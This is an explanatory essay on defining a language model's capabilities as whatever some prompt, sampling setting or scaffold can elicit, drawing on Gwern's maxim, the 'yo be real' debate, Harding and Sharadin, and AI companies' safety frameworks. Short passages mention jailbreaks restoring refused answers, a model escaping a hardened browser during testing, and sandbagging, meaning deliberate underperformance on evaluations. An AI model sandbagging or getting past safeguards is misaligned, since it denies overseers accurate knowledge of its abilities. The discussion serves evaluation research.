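# Defining a language model's capabilities as what some prompt can elicit

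## Language models, prompts and scaffolds

A capability of a language model is a task that the model can do, such as adding two numbers or translating French into English. People who build and test these models usually say, informally, that a model has a capability if some input text, or some program around the model, gets it to do the task. This idea spread in 2020, when early users of OpenAI's GPT-3 kept finding that the model could do a task it had previously failed if they reworded the request.

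### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a few digits. Given the sequence so far, it computes the probability that each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. The weights don't change when someone later uses the model.

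A program turns the model's list of probabilities into an answer by picking one token, appending it to the text, running the model on the longer text, and repeating this until the answer is complete. Picking the token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls it. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures let it pick less probable ones.

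In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti (2020) set GPT-3 up to answer silly questions with "yo be real", then asked how many bonks are in a quoit. The token "yo" had a probability of 35.91% and the runner-up, "A", had 17.50%, so at temperature 0 GPT-3 answered "yo be real". When Sabeti typed the "A" by hand, GPT-3 went on to state that a quoit has two bonks. At temperature 1, where tokens are sampled in proportion to their probability, the same model with the same input would start its answer with "A" roughly one time in six.

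A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and a server changes that order when it processes more or fewer users' requests together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. When the team fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical. Ordinary users still get one of several possible answers from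 a single run, so a careful tester reports a success rate.

### Queries, prompts and scaffolds

The prompt is the text that the model receives and continues or answers. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. In a conversation, the program adds the earlier exchange to the prompt for each new question, so a mistake in one of the model's answers can lead to more mistakes in later ones.

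Prompts can also include solved examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts, which contain zero, one or a few solved examples. In-context learning is when a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. It is debatable whether the model learns anything this way. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples mostly help to locate a task the model had already learned in training. They pointed out that a handful of sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French. On the larger of the two GPT-3 versions they tried, a prompt with only the names of the two languages and the French phrase beat one with ten solved translations. They made that comparison on a single task, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that are new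 to the model.

Two-digit addition shows why a task and its wording need separate names. A query is one instance of the task, here a pair of numbers such as 43 and 90. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and none of them is yet a prompt. Somebody has to word it, perhaps as "What is 43 plus 90?", or in the way that *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) describes for Google's small model Gemma-2-2b, with two solved sums in front:

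```
15 + 85 = 100
65 + 12 = 77
43 + 90 =
```

A prompting strategy is a rule that turns every query into a prompt, such as "write two solved sums of the same size, then the new one and an equals sign". The claim that a model can add two-digit numbers is about the queries, but researchers can only test it with prompts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a test on randomly chosen pairs of two-digit numbers, with each sum phrased as a question and preceded by solved examples. The largest GPT-3 model scored 100% on these sums and 80.2% on three-digit ones. A collection of queries like this, with correct answers and a scoring rule, is a benchmark, which lets people compare models on equal terms.

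Language models often run inside other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, uses "scaffolding" for additional programs that let a model plan ahead, pursue goals and interact with the world. A scaffold builds the prompts, runs tools, checks answers and tries again. For addition, it could be as simple as a script that asks the model each sum five times and keeps the most common answer, or one that passes the numbers to a calculator. The report also distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. When ChatGPT fails at a task, any of these parts may be the cause.

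### Abilities nobody wrote down

GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text, and people then found out what else it could do by trying things. A pocket calculator's abilities, by contrast, are written down before anyone switches it on. A programmer wrote the addition routine, the manual gives the largest number it accepts, and a wrong sum within that range is a fault. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collected his own and other people's GPT-3 finds on a long page that became a standard reference for early users. GPT-3 could write web-page code from a description in English, summarise films in emoji, and suggest plausible colour codes for a given emoji.

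GPT-3 could succeed at one task and fail at a related one that a person with the same ability would find easy. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) asked it for a line of Ruby code that reverses a list, and it gave a correct one. When he asked it to reverse a particular list of eight numbers, it put them in the wrong order. It also said that the number before 10,000 is nine thousand and ninety-nine. Lacker noted that such operations are simple for a customized program.

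A tester can check a calculator's behaviour against a specification, but has to work out a general model's specification from the tests. Each test uses a particular prompt, so a failure may be due to the model or to the prompt's wording.

### Gwern's maxim

Researchers had noticed before GPT-3 that what a model appears to know depends on the prompt. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues tested models by having them fill in blanks. They observed that "Obama worked as a" might bring out the right profession where "Obama is a" did not, and concluded that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model knows.

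Gwern, who had access to GPT-3 from June 2020, wrote on Twitter on 17 July, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. On his own page he wrote, "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works."

Gwern compared testing GPT-3 to giving a child an intelligence test. A child is unlikely to ace the test by accident but can easily fail it on purpose, so a low score from a child who dislikes the examiner means very little. GPT-3 could also score below its ability, though not on purpose, because it continued whatever kind of text the prompt resembled. A question about how many eyes a horse has could lead into a knock-knock joke. Gwern traced most errors to a context window too short for the task, a poor prompt,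 tokens that hide the individual letters and digits, or unlucky sampling. Sabeti likewise wrote in *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". He gave GPT-3 the same invented title and author under four different opening lines and ran each version five times. "Here is an award winning short story" produced more polished prose than a line that placed the story on a fan-fiction site.

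None of this was a controlled experiment. Sabeti judged the stories himself and knew which prompt had produced which, and Gwern's "overwhelming majority" was one skilled user's account of his own work. Gwern did not rule out negative conclusions, but he asked critics to exclude the four common causes before declaring a task beyond language models. He leaned towards a negative conclusion himself on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of ones and zeros holds an odd or an even number of ones. GPT-3 split its probability almost exactly evenly between the two answers however many examples he added, and he saw "no trace whatsoever" of learning from them. The maxim began as advice about what to check first, and other people later treated it as a definition.

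Most early prompt-writing techniques spread informally, through blogs and social media, as Reynolds and McDonell noted when they gathered some of them into an academic paper. The slogan has a formal counterpart in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024), which counts a fact as within a model's knowledge if at least one wording of the question gets the right answer.

### "Yo be real"

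The idea was first tested publicly in a dispute over how GPT-3 handles nonsense questions. Lacker had asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and it answered one. He had also asked how you sporgle a morgle, and it answered that you do it with a sporgle. He used OpenAI's default prompt for questions and answers, which consisted of five factual questions with correct replies, and he concluded that GPT-3 did not quite know how to say that a question is nonsense. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied with a different prompt. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples of nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 answered nonsense questions with "yo be real".

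Sabeti tried a longer version of this prompt on 51 questions at temperature 0. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The 29 include "How does a computer hard drive work?", which GPT-3 first labelled nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both examples in his prompt that began with "how" were nonsense, and GPT-3 answered correctly after he added two sensible ones. GPT-3 could not have answered five of the seven sensible questions it rejected, such as one asking for the password to Larry Page's email. It did worse on sensible questions that Sabeti made by rewording the nonsense examples in his prompt. For example, it answered "yo be real" to "Where do people learn to play piano?", apparently because the prompt contained a nonsense question about rocks learning the piano. GPT-3's answers therefore depended partly on how closely a question resembled the examples.

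The debate revived in June 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *The Economist* that GPT-3's serious answers to absurd questions showed how little it understood. The LessWrong user rictic replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022) with a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer questions about things that really happened and to say "yo be real" to nonsense. The prompt, which Simon Willison recorded in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, included no examples. With this prompt, rictic reported, GPT-3 could often tell real questions from nonsense.

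Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. If so, it would also respond "yo be real" to sensible questions that people rarely ask. Davis (2022) changed the prompt to allow a third reply, "I don't know", added three examples, and published all of the 25 or so questions he ran. GPT-3 responded "Yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It responded "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether a person can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. It answered seven questions and got five right. Davis judged that, on this very small sample, it sorted the questions better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

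These findings are compatible because rictic and Davis tested different tasks. A prompt did get GPT-3 to reject nonsense that it otherwise answered as if it made sense. But a prompt that made it reply "yo be real" to everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only nonsense questions. A test of whether a model can tell sense from nonsense must also include sensible questions, some of them odd, and use the same prompt throughout.

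Sampling settings also made the results harder to interpret. In the discussion under rictic's post, one reader showed GPT-3 answering "Yo be real" when asked for Warren Harding's great-grandparents and for the size of the house where the writer Lysander Spooner grew up. Another reader repeated the Harding question with the default settings and got several different replies, including two couples that looked invented, Harding's own parents, and "yo be real". This reader then had the program generate twenty answers each time and keep the most probable. GPT-3 now gave the sensible reply that there was no record of the size of Spooner's house, but it answered "Yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, a question it had answered correctly for the first reader. The second reader concluded that bad sampling had caused much of the trouble and that "the capability is there".

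Another commenter objected that the prompt made the task easier by warning the model to expect nonsense. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model should need strong evidence before it treats a question as nonsense. The commenter guessed at a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, which the warning might raise to about 1 in 3. To reach 80% confidence, the model would then need evidence that favours nonsense by a factor of 8, instead of about 40,000. With the warning, crude cues might be enough, such as words from distant subjects in one sentence. On this view, success was weaker evidence of understanding than Hofstadter's critics supposed.

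Within months, readers of the thread reported that OpenAI's new ChatGPT handled the old questions without any special prompt. Better-disguised nonsense remained a problem. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench consists of 100 senseless questions that use the correct vocabulary of fields such as law, medicine and physics. Arena (2026), a site that compares AI models, published its results for 88 model configurations. The share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and extra reasoning lowered it in several model families. The benchmark doesn't warn models that the questions are nonsense, so by Gwern's maxim, GPT-4o-mini's 2% doesn't show how the model would respond if its prompt included a line like rictic's.

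## The usual definition, part by part

Gwern's question of whether any prompt works doesn't specify which prompts count, how often a prompt has to work, or whether the same prompt has to work for the whole task. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) turned the idea into a definition that shows where these choices arise, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their definition, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the task's queries. Background conditions are everything around the model that a tester can vary, such as the prompt, the solved examples in it, the sampling settings, the tools and the scaffold.

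The usual definition can be called existential because it contains the words "there exists". Harding and Sharadin call it the orthodox analysis and suggest that people who work on machine learning already use it, mostly without stating it. They think it needs an extra condition, because a model can give right answers by coincidence.

In symbols:

```
M can do T   ⇔   for some c in K,  S(M, c, T) ≥ θ
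```

M is the model, T is the task, c is one set of background conditions, and K is the collection of all the sets that testers allow. S(M, c, T) is the share of the task's queries on which the model succeeds under c, and θ is the threshold that share must reach. Harding and Sharadin's wording leaves K and θ open, so two testers with the same results can disagree about what a model can do. GPT-3 scored 80.2% on three-digit sums, which is enough for a capability if θ is 75%. If θ is 95%, the model failed with one kind of prompt, but another might do better.

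### "Can" in ordinary speech

The orthodox analysis takes its name from a standard account of the word "can", which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis (1976) and the linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977). On this account, somebody can do something if their doing it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish and an ape could not, because he had the larynx and the nervous system for it, but that nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he couldn't speak Finnish. Both remarks are true, because only anatomy matters when Lewis compares himself with an ape, while an interpreter also needs to have learned the language.

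The existential definition holds a language model's weights fixed and lets everything else vary. If the weights could vary too, a model could do whatever further training would teach it, in the sense that Lewis could speak Finnish. Someone who says that ChatGPT can't do a task may be holding fixed the website, its hidden instructions and its filters, so they and someone who says the underlying model can do it may both be right.

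Harding and Sharadin also distinguish general abilities from abilities on a particular occasion. "Jian can hit a home run" may be true even if "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is false. They treat claims about what a model can do as claims about general abilities, so one failed run doesn't refute them.

### Where the model ends

Testers have to decide what M is before they can vary the conditions around it. Harding and Sharadin take M to be the function at the core of a language model that scores each possible next token. The weights and the architecture (the arrangement of the calculations that use the weights) determine this function. Everything else is a background condition, including the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the temperature, hidden instructions, content filters and tools. The same weights on two kinds of computer chip count as one model.

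Developers train a model's weights with one particular tokenizer, but testers sometimes change it, which is a reason to put the tokenizer outside the model. Harding and Sharadin cite Mirchandani and colleagues (2023), who significantly improved language models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles by cutting the text into tokens differently. Harding and Sharadin regard the model's boundary as largely a convention. They propose that the more consistently testers hold a feature fixed across all their evaluations, the more sense it makes to treat it as part of the model. Under this rule, the boundary depends on what testers happen to do, so a tokenizer that nobody had ever replaced would count as part of the model until somebody replaced it.

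It is harder to say whether a scaffold is a background condition or part of a new system. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an especially complex scaffold creates a new model, but they don't say how complex it has to be. A script that passes two numbers to a calculator is very simple. If it counts as a background condition, any model that can copy two numbers into the calculator can add, so saying that a model can add reveals almost nothing about its weights. If the script and the model together count as a new system, that system can add, but whether the model can add on its own remains an open question. The weights don't settle which description is correct, so a useful capability claim has to name the scaffold.

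*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for such claims. One entry identifies the system tested, including its architecture, parameters, name and version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. Another records the operational context, including how testers access the model, the temperature, the tools, the hardware, and any limits on tokens or queries. Two reports on the same model can then give different scores without contradicting each other, if they record different contexts.

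Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model. Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts an existing model's weights, and they see no difference in kind between this and training a new model that starts from those weights. If a small amount of fine-tuning makes a model succeed, they count this as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

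This matters for how companies test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on models that could cause severe harm, calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. OpenAI notes that this may require a separate variant, in which case the company is, strictly speaking, testing one model to learn about another. That is reasonable if removing the refusals took little training and changed little else.

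### Which conditions count

Most prompting strategies are templates, such as "What is x + y?", but Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function from queries to inputs. This includes a strategy that writes the correct sum into each prompt. Unless testers exclude such strategies, any model that can copy from its prompt will pass any test with an answer key.

Widening the collection K can only add capabilities, because any conditions under which a model succeeds are still in the larger collection. Adding a better scaffold therefore never takes a capability away, but it can overturn an earlier claim that a model lacked one. Testers also never try all the conditions in K, so the score measured by a whole search is a lower bound, as Jiang and colleagues concluded for a single prompt.

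OpenAI chooses which elicitation methods to include so that its evaluations approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". It includes the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available because an adversary would use them. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if it plans to release the weights, since an adversary could then fine-tune the model. By this definition, the same model can have more capabilities if its weights are released than if it is available only through a website.

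### Competence and performance

The case for letting conditions vary rests on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is what the speaker says on a given occasion, including slips caused by tiredness or distraction. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the distinction with an imaginary man named Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes in a dark room, but nobody would conclude that he has lost his skill, so a test of that skill should take place in good light.

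If a capability were a score with one fixed prompt, a model would gain and lose abilities each time a user reworded a request. The existential definition avoids this and also gives a plausible description of safety training, in which developers use people's judgments of a model's answers to make harmful ones rarer. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly leaves the underlying ability in place. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and further fine-tuning easily undoes it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, also bring the harmful answers back. A model that almost never writes hate speech in ordinary use can therefore still have the ability. If safety training left no prompt that could elicit hate speech, the existential definition would imply that the ability was gone, which Harding and Sharadin agree is the natural thing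 to say.

The comparison with Kevin is weaker than it looks, though, because people know why dim light makes a vase harder to judge, independently of any test of Kevin, and nobody has an equally good theory of prompts. When ten solved examples raise a model's score, they may have removed an obstacle, as a lamp does, or they may have taught the model the method. Reynolds and McDonell addressed this question when they argued that examples mostly help a model locate a task it has already learned. The distinction between competence and performance gives testers a good reason to vary the conditions, but they can't use it to determine which changes leave the competence unchanged.

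### What counts as success, and how often

For addition, success means giving the correct number. For most abilities, someone has to choose the queries and the rule for scoring the answers, and a bad choice can make it look as if the model's ability has changed. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding by Chen and colleagues (2023) that GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update. The updated model formatted its code differently, and the scoring rule didn't allow for the new format.

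The queries also have to fit the ability. If a tester shows Kevin only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his results are evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Harding and Sharadin describe several checks on a test. It should look like a test of the ability in question. Its results should agree with those of other tests of the same ability and differ from those of tests of other abilities. It should also resemble the situations in which people will use the model. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain many of them.

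The definition itself does not mention benchmarks, because nobody has built one for most abilities, and some may never have a good one. Examples include writing beautiful poetry, making new scientific discoveries, organising one particular person's calendar, and designing new pathogens, which would be dangerous to test directly.

OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities with proxies, which are easier or safer tasks that approximate the real one. If a model's results on these automated tests reach a preset level, the company may order deeper checks, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, says that some evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. This seems to reverse Gwern's maxim, but it makes sense for proxies. A model that can't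 answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't help to build a virus, while a model that answers them all may still fail in the laboratory. The maxim applies when the test is the task itself. Even with a proxy, a low score is evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard to get a high one.

The word "reliably" keeps the definition from becoming trivial. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random from the vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text that a language model could write. If one lucky success were enough, UNIFORM would count as capable of translating Finnish and proving theorems.

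Harding and Sharadin don't set a number for the threshold because it depends on the task. They note that people may worry about hate speech if there is any situation in which a model produces it. An attack on a computer that works once in twenty attempts is useful to an attacker who can see whether it worked, but a program that gets one sum in twenty wrong is no use to an accountant.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model always succeeds on the same queries. A model that succeeds in 60% of attempts may get the same 60% of queries right every time, or it may have a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any query. The difference matters to a user who can recognise a right answer and makes five attempts at every query. In the first case, the user gets right answers to 60% of the queries. In the second, the user gets at least one right answer to about 99% of them, because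 the chance of five failures in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

### One prompt for the whole test, or one for each question

Suppose a tester tries three prompts on a test of ten questions, with these results:

| Prompt | Questions answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 60% |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 40% |

The average score is 53%, and the best single prompt scores 60%. If the tester can pick a different prompt for each question, the score is 100%, because the model answers questions 1 to 6 correctly with prompt A, 7 to 9 with prompt B and 10 with prompt C.

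Harding and Sharadin's definition requires one set of conditions that works across the queries, so it corresponds to the 60% score. The 100% score comes from letting the conditions differ from query to query. With a success threshold of 80% and only these three prompts, the model lacks the ability if one prompt must be used for all ten questions, but has it if each question can have its own.

People use all three numbers. The average is close to what someone would get by writing a prompt without knowing which wording works best. A company that tunes its prompt before reporting a benchmark score is reporting the score of the best single prompt. Gwern's maxim is often about one question at a time. The rule in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* also takes one fact at a time, and treats it as known if any wording succeeds. A count of the facts known in this way corresponds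 to the 100%.

The two orders give different results only when testers restrict the prompting strategies, for example to one template for the whole test. Without a restriction, a strategy can be any function from queries to inputs, so "use A for questions 1 to 6, B for 7 to 9 and C for 10" is itself a single strategy, and it scores 100%.

A sensible restriction depends on how somebody would choose the prompt in practice. If questions 7 to 9 are all about dates and prompt B suits dates, a program could choose the prompt without knowing any answers. If nothing about the questions shows which prompt will work, only a person with the answer key can reach 100%. A user without the answer key can try all three prompts and check the results if checking is easy, as it is for opening a lock or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A patient who can't tell good medical advice from bad can't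 do this, but could still take the majority answer. In this example, at least two of the three prompts are right on each of questions 1 to 6, so a majority vote guarantees 60%, the same as the best single prompt.

Choosing a prompt for each question also makes luck look like ability. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, and a tester tries ten prompts on each question. The chance that at least one prompt gets the right answer is 1,023 in 1,024 for a single question, and 99% for every question on a ten-question test. Requiring a single prompt for the whole test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts has a 62% chance of finding one that gets all ten questions right. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on a new set.

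### Company rules

The existential definition now affects when AI companies delay or restrict their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI words most of the thresholds with "can" or "able to", but what counts as the model varies between them. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if "a tool-augmented model" can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In biology, it is enough that somebody could connect the model to tools and equipment to complete the work.

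Some of these thresholds depend on the people using a model as well as on the model. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Harding and Sharadin separate claims that a model can do something from claims that a user can do it with the model. They point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that can't create it alone. A tester who wants to know what novices can do with a model has to vary the novices as well as the prompts.

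Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has similar wording. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems "with the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. For new weapons, the test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

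Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. One is based on what a model can do within a cost limit. The model would have to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress runs at double its expected rate and automation is a plausible cause. To judge that, it has to examine how its models are affecting the pace of research.

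Both companies use words such as "significantly" and "many" instead of giving a success rate. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Company frameworks have also influenced the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. The law also shapes the frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both the company's public summary of its safety practices under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the document required by California's frontier AI law. In it, OpenAI repeats that a single round of elicitation, the search for conditions under which a model does well, gives a lower bound on what may emerge in use. OpenAI therefore presents the existential idea to regulators as part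 of its compliance, although the wording is its own and not the Code's. Much of the EU AI Act, by contrast, depends on a system's intended purpose.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this means that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without a human directing it.

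Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that material about those flaws had been in the training data, so it built a new version with 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

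OpenAI's published benchmark results for Astra came from a special access programme for security work, and the company notes that they don't describe the default version. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, so most people who asked for such an attack would get a refusal. The model still has the ability under the existential definition, because it shows that ability under some conditions.

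### Caution

Companies have a practical reason to prefer this definition for dangerous capabilities. Attackers look for a prompt that works, and they can keep looking after the developer has finished testing. Scaffolds also improve after a model's release, which OpenAI gives as its reason for treating any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". An average over typical prompts would not show what a determined attacker could elicit.

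A weak search can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic's published history of its policy (2026) records that in October 2024 the company admitted some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to write out its reasoning). Anthropic judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

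A model might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Gwern's comparison with a child who deliberately fails a test didn't fit GPT-3, but OpenAI now lists sandbagging among the risks it studies. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

No test covers every condition, so companies need a margin of safety when they act on a negative result. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This margin shrinks as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that it was becoming harder to rule this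 out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. It also expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) includes a plan to revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect future models and the environments in which they operate.

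### Fair comparison

The existential definition also gives a way to compare models that do best with different prompts. Suppose that model X scores 60% with prompt A and 40% with prompt C, and that model Y scores 50% with A and 80% with C. A tester who uses only prompt A will conclude that X is better, and one who uses only prompt C will conclude that Y is. If each model gets its own best prompt, Y scores higher, 80% to 60%. Harding and Sharadin recommend this last comparison. They argue that giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because the same conditions can hold one model back more than another.

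Percy Liang and colleagues (2022) made the opposite choice in HELM, a large project that tests many language models on the same tasks. They used the same prompts for all models and avoided what they called "model-specific incantations". They accepted that other prompts would give better scores and might change the ranking, but they treated prompts as part of the user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin object that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do. Both methods are reasonable for their own purpose, and HELM's is more useful to someone choosing a model for staff who will never tune a prompt.

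Giving each model its best prompt is fair only if the testers search equally hard for each model's prompt. A company can spend months tuning prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's. The definition refers to the best conditions that exist, but a published comparison can only use the best ones the testers found, so the company's own model may score higher because of the extra tuning.

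## How much prompts and scaffolds change a model's score

Extra tuning can matter a great deal, because the same model can score very differently when a tester changes only the layout of the prompt. Sclar and colleagues (2023) gave several open-source models few-shot prompts for tasks from SuperNaturalInstructions and found that small changes to the template moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though a gap that large was not typical. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues found that a template's success with one model was a poor guide to its success with another.

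Maia Polo's team ran 15 open models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They used 100 prompt templates, which differed in details such as colons and dashes. The template made little difference to a model's average score across all subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, most models' best and worst templates were about 10 points apart. Part of that gap is probably luck, because a subject has only about 250 questions on average, and the best and worst of 100 scores on such a short test would differ somewhat even if all the templates were equally good.

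Prompt wording also matters when one model grades the answers of others. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded four models of similar ability using 100 versions of the judging instructions, while the four models' own prompts stayed the same. Their ranking changed in 36% of the versions.

Running every template on every question takes a lot of compute, so Maia Polo and colleagues borrowed a statistical model from educational testing. It uses a small sample of the combinations to estimate how good each template is and how hard each question is. With 200 evaluations, less than 1% of all the combinations for an average MMLU subject, they could estimate the median template's score well. Estimating the extremes took more evaluations. They interpret the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could reach, and the 5th as what an unskilled user might get. Defining a capability as what some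 prompt can elicit depends on the top of this range, which is hard to estimate.

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps of 76 and 10 points are weak evidence about how much layout matters for 2026 models. In the 2026 results below, the large effects come from scaffolds.

### Step-by-step answers

A search for good prompts can include only methods that somebody has thought of. In 2022, Wei and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out the steps before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so it can solve a word problem in small pieces instead of having to choose the first token of the answer with nothing written down.

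The method made existing large models better at arithmetic. Anyone who tested those models in 2021 would have underestimated them, even using every technique published by then. Other methods followed within the year. Wang and colleagues sampled several chains of reasoning and kept the most common answer, and Zhou and colleagues had models split a hard problem into easier ones and solve them in order.

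### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. At each step, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal moves, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. It scores models against the median number of actions used by the people who finished each level. To get 100%, a model must finish every level in no more actions than that median.

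ARC Prize calls a scaffold a harness, and its standard harness was deliberately simple and had no tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then took the lead with 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reviewed Sol's games and blamed two features of the scaffold. Sol reasons privately before each move, and the scaffold deleted that reasoning after the move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

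OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old text instead of dropping it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The 38.3% doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5, because the leaderboard uses a different, semi-private set of games. Even with the standard scaffold, Sol had done better on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

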